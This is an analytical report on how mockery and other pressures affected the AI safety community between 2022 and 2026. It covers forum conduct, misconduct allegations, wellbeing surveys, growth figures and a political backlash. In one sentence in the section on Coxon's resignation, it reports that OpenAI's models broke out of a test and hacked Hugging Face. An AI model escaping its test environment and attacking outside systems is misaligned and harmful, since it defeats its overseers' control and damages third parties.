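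Members also disagreed about how often Yudkowsky snaps at people. One regular thought almost everyone who argues online a lot eventually does it, and listed several well-known rationalists. One person on that list reread about a hundred of their own recent comments, found no snapping, and estimated that a typical LessWrong comment by Yudkowsky was about as abrasive as the rudest 2% of their own. The regular replied that this person had snapped in that very discussion, and that most of Yudkowsky's public writing in 2025 was in the book and its online appendices, which contained no abuse. Both could be right, because Yudkowsky is much politer in the book than in forum arguments.

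Another member objected that other well-known bloggers lose their temper with opponents, while Yudkowsky insults his allies, the effective altruists. The regular replied that Yudkowsky doesn't regard them as good allies. Someone else pointed out that he can also be kind to them. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, disgracing its founder, who was one of effective altruism's biggest donors. Yudkowsky then wrote an essay urging effective altruists not to blame themselves.

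Outside mockery may be partly responsible for Yudkowsky's rudeness. The regular blamed snapping on long arguments with unreasonable people, and another member thought Yudkowsky had grown more hostile because he felt surrounded by hostility. If so, outsiders indirectly caused some of the harm that members do to each other. But one person remembered asking him for his AI forecast over lunch at a workshop about ten years earlier, and said he blew a raspberry and fell asleep. This doesn't rule out mockery as a cause, because people had already been laughing at him for years by then.

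### Members who keep quiet

When Yudkowsky learned that a reader had written a list of disagreements with him but hadn't published it, he worried that such people expected social pushback from others as well as from him. "Respectfully, no shit Sherlock," a LessWrong commenter replied, and blamed a community leader for making it normal to condescend to people with questions. The commenter wanted to follow the research and join in as a layperson, but would never post criticisms on the site, believing that even if Yudkowsky ignored them, someone who had learned from his example would not.

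Few people have said so plainly that hostility silenced them, and this commenter blamed Yudkowsky, the movement's best-known member. The commenter's caution resembles what Janes and Olson saw in people who had just watched someone get mocked. Thinking too much about Yudkowsky's predictions had also damaged the commenter's mental health. Both problems came from inside the movement, so a friendlier SneerClub would not have solved either of them.

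Another reader defended Yudkowsky's right to be angry about a problem he had given his life to. But Yudkowsky had also complained that idiots with poor ideas were drowning the field, and the reader thought that people with good ideas would then keep quiet too, since they couldn't be sure he didn't mean them. Someone else recommended a book on avoiding disasters, which advises leaders to arrange regular chats with junior staff so that nobody has to take the initiative to report a problem.

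A newcomer to the EA Forum complained that readers downvoted them without explaining why. They had commented that it was ironic to debate rights for AI while people still argue over basic human rights. The comment's low score forced them to wait five days between posts. Their next post, which argued that AI is already unsafe because it learns from unsafe humans, got more downvotes and no replies. The newcomer concluded that the forum was an echo chamber.

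A commenter answered that every intellectual community ignores some contributions, and that people whose posts deserve to be ignored feel just as unfairly treated as people whose posts don't. That is a good reason not to accept the newcomer's explanation, but a one-line reply might have made the forum more welcoming. Wikipedia lost many well-meaning newcomers after its editors began rejecting more of their work, often without discussion.

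Experienced members leave too. One person who had used the EA Forum for more than seven years had mostly stopped posting there and on LessWrong because of nitpicking. They reposted an essay arguing that a community needs one or two people like Socrates, who question everything, but that a crowd of imitators will drive out anyone who builds things. According to the essay, when a LessWrong member asked former contributors what would bring them back, many named harsh comments as a major drawback, and the commenter they complained about most often didn't write posts of their own.

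The person who reposted the essay guessed that for every well-known departure, ten to more than a hundred other people leave silently, but didn't explain how they arrived at this estimate. Another user had seen effective altruists admit that they were scared to post, then join in pile-ons against others. A more positive user, who was also anxious about posting, thought the forum was politer than most because its moderators are paid and its critics usually begin by thanking the writer.

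These complaints are mostly about criticism, which the movement can't simply eliminate. A forum might be pleasant if nobody pointed out mistakes, but people might then spend years working on a bad idea. The commenter silenced by Yudkowsky's example wanted to offer criticism, and the reader with the unpublished list had already written some. People like them would benefit from a rule against condescension, but one against nitpicking might silence them again.

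### Asking Yudkowsky to stop appearing in public

In May 2026 a member of the EA Forum asked Yudkowsky to stop making public appearances, though they hoped he would keep writing. The immediate reason was the paid debate with an anonymous "AI lab director". The member also complained that Yudkowsky had worn a steampunk-inspired outfit to the debate, when journalists had already written about his odd clothes. Their other complaints were that he had no degree to impress strangers and wasn't a charismatic speaker. They cited a poll on a Reddit forum for fans of the podcaster Sam Harris, in which 300 of 571 people answered "No" when asked whether to take Yudkowsky seriously.

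This member wanted to reduce ridicule by changing the target's behaviour rather than the behaviour of the people mocking him. That makes some sense, because the movement might persuade one colleague but can't control thousands of strangers. The post quotes an earlier remark by Yudkowsky that he might change, or more likely withdraw from public view, if the matter ever looked like "the difference between death and life".

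Yudkowsky's reputation seems to have kept a few people away. In a LessWrong discussion in 2022, one member described a brother who had decided not to worry about AI because Yudkowsky seemed "culty". The brother's main examples were two old stories. In one, Yudkowsky banned discussion of "Roko's basilisk", the idea that a future AI might punish people who hadn't helped to create it, and the ban made the idea famous. In the other, he played an AI trying to talk its way out of a box and refused to publish the transcripts. The same member knew of a very influential cultural figure who lost interest in rationalism after a Google researcher linked it to the far right. Both accounts are second-hand. Mockers may have helped to spread the stories about Yudkowsky, but his own choices gave rise to them.

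Even so, a movement has good reasons not to choose its speakers based on mockery. Another member in that discussion thought that without Yudkowsky far fewer people would have taken the danger seriously. Online reactions are a poor guide to a speaker's overall effect, because people who laugh at an interview often post about it, while those it persuades may just order the book. The poll is also weak evidence, because its voters might have rejected Yudkowsky's argument whatever he wore, and nobody asked them about other advocates.

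A new speaker might not escape hostility either. Jacob Coxon's experience at AI companies didn't protect him from falsehoods about his career. If campaigners dropped whoever was ridiculed most, their opponents would learn that ridicule could remove an effective speaker. The safest replacement would probably be someone with a good degree, a pleasant voice and ordinary clothes, which is a strange standard for a movement that wants to include people of different backgrounds.

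Campaigners could instead show members of the public recordings of several speakers and measure which ones they believe. If Yudkowsky did badly, the movement would have a reason to use other speakers for those audiences. He could also turn down a shouting match because it was a poor way to explain anything, and still give interviews.

### Sexism, misconduct and abusive groups

In 2023, eight women told a journalist that sexual harassment and abuse were distressingly common among rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Five of them alleged sexual assault or other sexual misconduct. One said that after she confronted a prominent AI researcher, she lost job offers and speaking invitations. Another reported a man to the police and said that people in the community then questioned her mental health. She moved to Canada, where she kept working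 on AI.

These are allegations, and some members objected to how the journalist presented them. One, who knew the Bay Area groups well, said many of the incidents were years old and the article gave few dates. This member's group house had barred one of the accused men, and a friend had said another was barred from meet-ups for readers of Scott Alexander's blog. Others replied that some of the accused still had influential friends. They also pointed out that any impression of how safe the community was would leave out women who had already left, or had heard warnings and never joined.

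The movement's organisations have admitted some failures. In 2018 two people accused a volunteer at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, of abusing them during relationships with him. A committee at the centre largely cleared him of earlier claims and called him an ally. After an outcry, the centre apologised for its "terribly inadequate" response, dissolved the committee and banned him from its events.

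A more recent case involves the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and the EA Forum. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, published in February 2026, an employee named Fran says that after she was raped, in an incident unconnected with her work, a colleague wrote and circulated a document that included a sexualised description of the rape and speculation about her mental health. She says at least 11 people eventually received it. According to Fran, an independent investigator found that managers hadn't recognised this as sexual harassment or taken reasonable steps to prevent it, but hadn't knowingly allowed it. In its reply, CEA apologised and admitted that she should never have had to force it to act.

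Such misconduct can exclude people far more directly than a joke. A senior researcher might be able to cancel a victim's job offer, which a stranger who calls someone a "doomer" usually can't do. Victims may also have to keep meeting the person they accused, because the same few hundred people often share offices and houses and go to the same parties. The harm to inclusiveness is also easier to see, because nearly all the accusers in the 2023 article were women.

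Abusive groups inside the movement have harmed other members or driven them out. Brennan, a rationalist who interviewed ten people with knowledge of such groups, describes a Burning Man camp, a research organisation whose staff came to believe in demons, and the Zizians, a small group linked to six violent deaths. Most interviewees mainly blamed the groups' beliefs. Groups with practical aims, such as learning to program, usually stayed healthy, while those that spent ten hours at a time analysing each other's motives often did not.

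None of those interviewees blamed ridicule of AI risk, but other kinds of rejection played a part. Many members of the abusive groups were poor, mentally ill or traumatised, and transgender people were especially likely to belong to them. Some had lost their families' support and saw the group as a refuge. Fear of AI made matters worse, because an ordinary job seems pointless if humanity is about to die. People who couldn't find useful work on AI safety sometimes attached themselves to whichever group would accept them.

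### Whether hostile attention exposed real problems

Publicity about these cases seems to have done some good. Some of the women in the 2023 article told an EA Forum member that they felt safe to speak because they had left those circles and made friends elsewhere. The member thought many of the claims were already known in those circles but many others were new, and complained that LessWrong users had been too dismissive. The member was also grateful that CEA was putting more effort into the problem, although Fran's account suggests that CEA still had much to improve by 2026.

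But the people who exposed the problems were mainly victims, a journalist and other members, not mockers. Much of the outcry in 2018 came from rationalists, and Fran spent months writing her account after raising the matter internally. Mockery might have made readers more willing to believe the allegations, or made insiders quicker to dismiss them as another attack. After all, it had already led an EA Forum moderator to overreact to the August 2023 post about Yudkowsky.

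Fear of bad publicity may also have kept some problems hidden. One woman said people had told her that allegations of misconduct harmed AI safety. A person who ran a shared house recalled that someone mediating a complaint had asked her to consider "the consequences for the community". A movement that expects outsiders to use scandals against it has a motive to keep them quiet. Hostile attention could therefore give victims an audience but also discourage them from speaking.

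### What members say in surveys

Surveys should be more reliable than stories for judging which causes matter most. The most relevant is a 2026 survey by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes self-improvement tools. It invited people who worked, or had once worked, on problems such as AI safety, animal welfare and global health to describe anonymously the psychological challenges of that work. About 80 people responded, though the number varied between 60 and 110 depending on the question (Rodriguez, 2026).

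Spencer Greenberg, who runs Clearer Thinking, discussed the results in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The typical respondent chose six challenges from a list. Burnout affected 59%, guilt 56% and anxiety or worry 54%, although few people appeared to have a clinical disorder. Because of these challenges, 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. The results bear unevenly on the possible causes of distress:

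| Possible cause | Closest figure in the reported results |
|---|---|
| Overwork | 68% had trouble switching off after work |
| Fear of catastrophe | 22% feared death, their own or other people's |
| Strained relationships | 32% felt lonely or isolated, and 28% had relationship difficulties connected to their work |
| Insecure work | None |
| Conflict between members | None |
| Mockery or harassment by outsiders | None |

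The evidence closest to outside hostility comes from therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They told the interviewer that clients feel isolated because strangers, friends and family think they are alarmist, weird, "doomers" or in a cult. They also described people losing close friends inside the movement over disagreements such as whether it is acceptable to do safety work at a company like OpenAI. The 32% who felt lonely must include people with each of these problems, and others who were lonely because they had moved to a new city.

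When respondents described their challenges in their own words, only about 13% mentioned loneliness or relationship difficulties, and about 9% fear of death. Being seen as a doomer can explain only part of that 13%. This is modest evidence that outside contempt isn't the main problem for most members, though mockery could add to anxiety or burnout without respondents mentioning it. The sample was small and self-selected, and it included people from several cause areas besides AI.

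A few respondents complained that the survey had no option for saying that starting work on a problem had improved their mental health by relieving their sense of hopelessness. Their distress had come from the danger itself. Such fear has affected a few people much more seriously. A former MIRI employee spent three weeks in hospital in 2017 with delusions that she had destroyed parts of the world. She later attributed the delusions partly to her job, which sometimes involved imagining extreme torture by AI. She had also taken psychedelic drugs.

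Ordinary working conditions may explain much of the rest. In the comments on *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem seem*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, one reader compared Clearer Thinking's survey with studies of young academics. In an international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, slightly more than the 45% in Clearer Thinking's survey. The reader warned that it is flattering to blame distress on the importance of one's work when the cause may be long hours and competition for status.

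Another reader objected that academics have poor pay and insecure jobs, while AI safety has plenty of money. A further comment disputed this with figures from MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers and had recently accepted only 4% to 7% of applicants. MATS followed up 18 fellows five months after their extended training. A third were doing independent research, and three (about 17%) were unemployed. Many others in the field rely on a series of short fellowships. The MATS sample is too small to show how insecure the whole field is, but these figures make job worries a plausible cause of distress unrelated to jokes.

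In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026), someone who spent a summer at Constellation, a workspace that many AI safety organisations share, also mentions seeing a fair amount of burnout. The writer asks whether the movement thinks as carefully about people after they join as it does about recruiting them.

Larger surveys cover effective altruists in general, including many who don't work on AI. In 2024, 14% of respondents said their experiences with effective altruism and its community had worsened their mental health, while 37% said they had improved it. Average satisfaction with the community was 7.1 out of 10, compared with 7.3 in 2020. Men averaged 7.2 and everyone else 6.9, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Men were also slightly more likely to expect to stay. White and non-white respondents were about equally satisfied.

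The sex difference is real but small among people who answered. It would be larger if women who had experienced misconduct had already left, but a survey of current members can't measure that. In another analysis of why members were dissatisfied, men were more likely than others to mention scandals and leadership, and less likely to mention an excessive focus on AI. This is evidence against scandals explaining the whole sex difference.

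The collapse of FTX also hurt morale, and the movement's own judgement was part of the problem. In Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* (2024), 46% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that they wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, and 41% thought it had a leadership vacuum. Outsiders mocked effective altruists harshly over FTX, but many members would have been upset about the lost money and the fraud even without the mockery.

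The reported results from these surveys don't separate mockery from other causes, so we can't tell from them how it ranks. Researchers could fairly easily add a question about it to a survey like Rethink Wellbeing's *How Are EAs Really Doing?* (2026), a 15-minute survey that asked effective altruists what most limits their performance and wellbeing. The most suggestive existing figure may be from the 2024 survey, which asked how comfortable people felt telling others about their involvement in effective altruism. Only 53% chose an answer above the middle of the scale. The rest might have been afraid of ridicule, ashamed of FTX or unsure how to explain the idea.

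## What happened to the movement's size, money and standing while it was mocked

The AI safety movement grew quickly while people were mocking it, which seems to count against the claim that ridicule drives people away. But most of the growth figures come from organisations that also recruit members and raise money, and nearly all of the figures predate the political attacks of September 2026.

### Staff, fellows and students

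In 2022 a member of the EA Forum estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety, 300 of them on technical research. For 2025 the same member estimated about 1,100, with 600 on technical research and 500 on other work such as policy and campaigning, which is growth of roughly 40% a year. The member searched for organisations online, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated their staff from their websites. Readers reported both undercounts and overcounts. Someone at a Berkeley research centre counted about 18 technical staff where the list had 10, while someone at a Cambridge institute guessed that only a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant risks. The total could be wrong by hundreds, but errors like these probably wouldn't hide a decline.

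The field is still tiny compared with the AI industry. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Training programmes grew even faster. The research fellowship MATS had 31 fellows and 7 mentors in the summer of 2022, and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in the summer of 2026. Applications rose too. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,184, 1,454 and 2,210 completed applications for three successive summer cohorts, and 878 and 1,296 for the two winter cohorts between them. MATS compiled these numbers to improve its selection process, so it had little reason to exaggerate them.

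BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses, reports 400 participants in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and more than 10,000 in total by 2026. Some studied biosecurity rather than AI. BlueDot raises money to train more people, so it has an interest in looking popular. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowship in 2025.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
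|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff (EA Forum member's estimate) | 400 in 2022 | 1,100 in 2025 |
| MATS fellows | 31 in summer 2022 | 120 in summer 2026 |
| Completed MATS applications | 1,184 for summer 2024 | 2,210 for summer 2026 |
| BlueDot course participants | 400 in 2022 | 3,500 in 2024 |

These figures are least informative about the campaign groups, which ridicule should hurt most if the Swedish activists are a good guide. The EA Forum member's list has 20 staff at PauseAI and 10 at ControlAI, another campaign group, but leaves out volunteers and supporters. If campaign groups did recruit slowly, ridicule would be only one possible reason. Transformer argues that the movement's cautious demands, such as asking chief executives to promise a pause if everyone else pauses too, limit how many people it can rally.

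The number of fellows and staff is also a poor measure of deterrence, because far more people want these positions than can have them. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 2,203 applicants and 126 offers (5.7%) for summer 2026, whereas MATS accepted about a third of its applicants in summer 2022. If ridicule put off one potential applicant in five, MATS would otherwise have had about 2,750 applications, but still only about 120 places. The loss would affect how able or varied the fellows were without changing their number.

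Employers have more trouble finding experienced people. In April 2026, another EA Forum member reviewed the field's hiring needs and found shortages of senior researchers who could supervise others, senior operations staff and people with both technical and policy skills. Among other reasons, the member said that most training programmes look for researchers and that moving from a business career into AI safety takes enormous effort. Ridicule could also play a part, because someone halfway through a successful career has more reputation to lose than a recent graduate, but the member's explanations are simpler.

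### Who applied

The share of women among applicants to MATS rose, according to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, which gives the gender of applicants who stated it, from the winter of 2024–25 onwards. If hostility drives away a larger share of women than of men, the share of women might be expected to fall as the mockery gets worse.

| Cohort | Women | All who stated a gender | Women's share |
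|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 126 | 517 | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | 228 | 845 | 27% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 205 | 700 | 29% |
| Summer 2026 | 430 | 1,373 | 31% |

This is decent evidence against a worsening exodus of women, at least among people who want to do research, though the gender figures leave out roughly four in ten applicants. MATS also can't tell whether the rise came from its own efforts or from a change in the wider pool. Ridicule could still have had an effect, because women's share might have risen to 35% without it.

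In the same records, the recorded share of applicants with doctorates fell from 28% for the winter of 2025–26 to 8% for the following summer. This probably doesn't mean that established researchers stayed away, because the summer percentages for all levels of education add up to only 75%, while those for earlier cohorts add up to about 100%. The unrecorded 25% could easily include enough people with doctorates to account for the drop.

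MATS didn't ask applicants how well they cope with hostility. A cohort could have more women than the last one and still consist mostly of people who enjoy arguing. That selection effect would do the most damage to a movement's ability to hear criticism.

### A donor who withdrew

The best-known case in which ridicule supposedly cost the movement money is that of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder. By 2024 Open Philanthropy could no longer use his money for almost any project to build up the rationalist community. The head of the organisation that runs LessWrong told supporters that Moskovitz had asked Open Philanthropy to stop funding the area. The news led one of the rationalists' critics to urge others to keep sneering.

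Moskovitz himself described his concerns about the movement as moral, not reputational, in a now-deleted EA Forum post, according to another critic who found it. An essay he published in February 2024 supports that account. As the critics summarise it, he objected to people who used "decoupling", the habit of considering an idea apart from its context, as an excuse to explore eugenics. He also thought Yudkowsky was unreasonably confident that AI would soon bring doom, and warned that utilitarian reasoning can lead to ugly conclusions.

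But Moskovitz also cared about reputation. He suggested in a comment that if the brand weren't "so toxic", its supporters might have found more than one foundation like his after 20 years. A donor may also prefer to cite his conscience rather than his public image. Moral disagreement still seems the better explanation for the withdrawal, because he had publicly made specific objections before people on LessWrong were discussing it.

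Mockers may have played a smaller part by drawing attention to the posts about race that Moskovitz disliked. If so, they helped spread a complaint he considered justified, and the rationalists could have kept his money only by changing what they tolerated. He could also have found the posts on his own. The critic who said sneering was working offered no evidence beyond his withdrawal of funding.

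MIRI's income fell as well. A critic who reviewed its finances reported donations of about $25 million in 2021 and less than $2 million a year afterwards. A December 2025 fundraiser with a $6 million goal had raised $1.2 million when the critic wrote. The 2021 total was unusually high because two cryptocurrency donors gave $20 million of it in a boom year for cryptocurrency. MIRI has also given up most of the research that earlier donors paid for.

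Other parts of the movement had no such trouble. BlueDot raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded AI safety work for years and continued to do so despite Moskovitz's objections to the rationalists.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and that some people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, who put the risk at more than 10%. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

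Coxon's finances mattered because sceptics had long suspected that such warnings were advertising. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested, and had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said that "the word doom is kind of silly", but insisted that industry leaders expected a real chance of extinction. This resembles the behaviour Marx Ferree described, in which people keep a belief but avoid its mocked label, although Coxon may have just disliked the word.

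Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and attracted much less attention. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, says the public had become more receptive by September, and he credits events with spreading the movement's message. He mentions the incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face, and breakthroughs such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Lambert had no wish to flatter the movement, since he thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

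Polling by Blue Rose Research, which Johnston cites, suggested that the importance of AI to the public had increased more in one week than in the previous year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most powerful models.

### The backlash

Attacks on Coxon began almost immediately. Lambert reports that people searched his account data and personal life for reasons to dismiss him. On 14 September President Trump told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax. A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior defence official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) describes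 these remarks as part of a dispute over whether slower development would let China overtake the United States.

Others claimed, as Johnston summarises it, that the concern about AI was a "psyop" (psychological operation), perhaps run on behalf of the big technology companies. The most careful version came from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argues that Coxon had feared advanced AI long before he joined either company, and that a network of effective altruists helped him stage his exit. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

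Lambert agrees that there was some coordination. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Lambert suspects that he asked advocacy groups to spread the word. But Lambert considers this normal practice and thinks nobody involved expected such an enormous response. If Goertzel's account is correct, it would undermine the story of an innocent programmer who suddenly became frightened, but it wouldn't show that Coxon was wrong about AI or that the public's alarm was part of a plan.

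### What Johnston counted

Johnston's analysis is the only attempt found so far to measure this backlash. He used AI tools and keyword searches to find his 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, then charted how often each of the nine lines of attack appeared each day. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but each spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Johnston thinks an essay by Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier", helped turn attention to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

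He names several accounts with political or industry ties: the advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy, and the All-In podcast. Frequent posters without known ties included Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and Jim Stewartson, a left-wing commentator who dismisses fears about AI as industry hype.

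Johnston thinks the industry's allies have "less-than-pure motivations" and that the charge of running an influence campaign applies to them as much as to their targets. Eight months earlier, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) alleged that more than a dozen conservative influencers were taking part in a coordinated effort against limits on selling AI chips to China. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

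Johnston searched only for attacks, so his 10,000 examples could make up half of all posts about AI risk that month or one in a thousand. To measure the share, he would have needed a random sample of all posts on the subject.

The evidence of industry links has a similar weakness. People who post a lot about AI often work in the industry or invest in it, so a sample of the movement's supporters might also show many industry ties. Comparing the two groups could show whether the attackers' ties were unusual. A spike after a major news story doesn't prove coordination, since people with the same interests may react the same way independently. Payments or shared scripts would be far stronger evidence.

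Even so, the analysis suggests that the backlash was more than strangers making jokes. Some of the people mocking the movement had money or political power at stake, and one account belonged to the Pentagon. An AI safety researcher who hopes to work for the government has more reason to worry about that account than about SneerClub.

### Questions that deserve an answer

Some attackers raised reasonable points, occasionally in the middle of unreasonable ones. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likens AI safety experts to the "censorship industry" and objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders. Her views on immigration have no bearing on whether METR tests models well. But the foundation also calls METR "Anthropic's favored 'third-party evaluator'", when pressure was growing to place such evaluators inside AI companies by law. If that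 happened, the public would need to know who pays the evaluators, what they may publish and whether a company can get rid of the ones it dislikes.

The movement also has awkward ties to AI companies. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that *Time* magazine found deep links to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist. Still, people who warn that a race between these companies could kill everyone ought to explain why their own community helped them enter it. Many supporters would reply that they wanted cautious people in the lead. Coxon's resignation is some evidence that this hasn't worked, although he told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors.

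In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) accuses the rationalist community of fostering abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy, and asks who will check the people who want to check AI. These accusations have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. But several women have reported misconduct in the Bay Area, so questions about behaviour are not merely a smear, and they become more pressing when members of a community ask for public authority.

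Critics also disputed the movement's priorities. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. Security specialists who spoke to Hall for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* wanted tighter oversight of AI agents. One of them, Artem Dinaburg, described the recent break-ins as mostly security incidents, which engineers already know something about preventing.

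Even Greenwood, whose parody about drone bloggers had the money going to inexperienced people, had a point, given AI safety's shortage of senior researchers.

### Public opinion after the attacks

The attacks did not stop the public from worrying. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini thinks hostility to AI grew after the administration began its campaign, and wonders whether the attacks gave effective altruism its biggest platform ever. But a single poll can't show a rise, and Coxon's posts and the weeks of news coverage that followed are a more obvious cause of any increase than the Pentagon's slogan.

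A voter could agree that AI might destroy humanity and still regard effective altruists as a strange sect. Forlini mentions that 70% of effective altruists lean left and that most are male, white and highly educated, which makes it easy for opponents to portray them as an out-of-touch elite. Some observers feared that the attacks would break up an emerging bipartisan agreement. If that happened, the movement might keep the public's concern but lose the Republican votes it needs to pass laws.

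Johnston believed the backlash was working "in many ways", because several politicians and the White House had taken up its arguments. This is compatible with Forlini's impression, because the movement's standing with the administration could fall while public concern about AI rose.

### Growth with and without ridicule

To find out whether ridicule harmed the movement, researchers would have to compare its growth with the growth it would have had without the ridicule. AI improved enormously between 2022 and 2026, and each new system gave people another reason to worry or to look for a career in the field. The number of training places also increased. These changes could have produced rapid growth even if ridicule turned away thousands of people, as the invented example of 100 potential joiners illustrated.

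Nobody counts the people who stayed away from AI safety, and the records of BlueDot and MATS can't include them. A survey asking computer science students whether they had considered the field, and why they decided against it, would reach some of them.

These figures also predate the weeks when the president and the Pentagon joined in the mockery. MATS finished its analysis in May 2026, and the EA Forum member's estimate dates from 2025, so they cover only the earlier years of jokes about Yudkowsky. Applications for 2027 programmes will be more informative, although they will also reflect the attention that Coxon brought.

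Comparing organisations within the movement may be more informative than measuring its total size. If discredit weakens as it spreads from a person to their associates, as Goffman thought, ridicule of Yudkowsky should most hurt the organisations closest to him. Funding roughly fits this prediction, since MIRI and rationalist community-building lost support while BlueDot raised more than ever. But other factors could explain the losses. Moskovitz had moral objections, and MIRI had unusually high income in 2021 and then changed its work. A donor could also think Yudkowsky is wrong about AI without having seen any ridicule of him.
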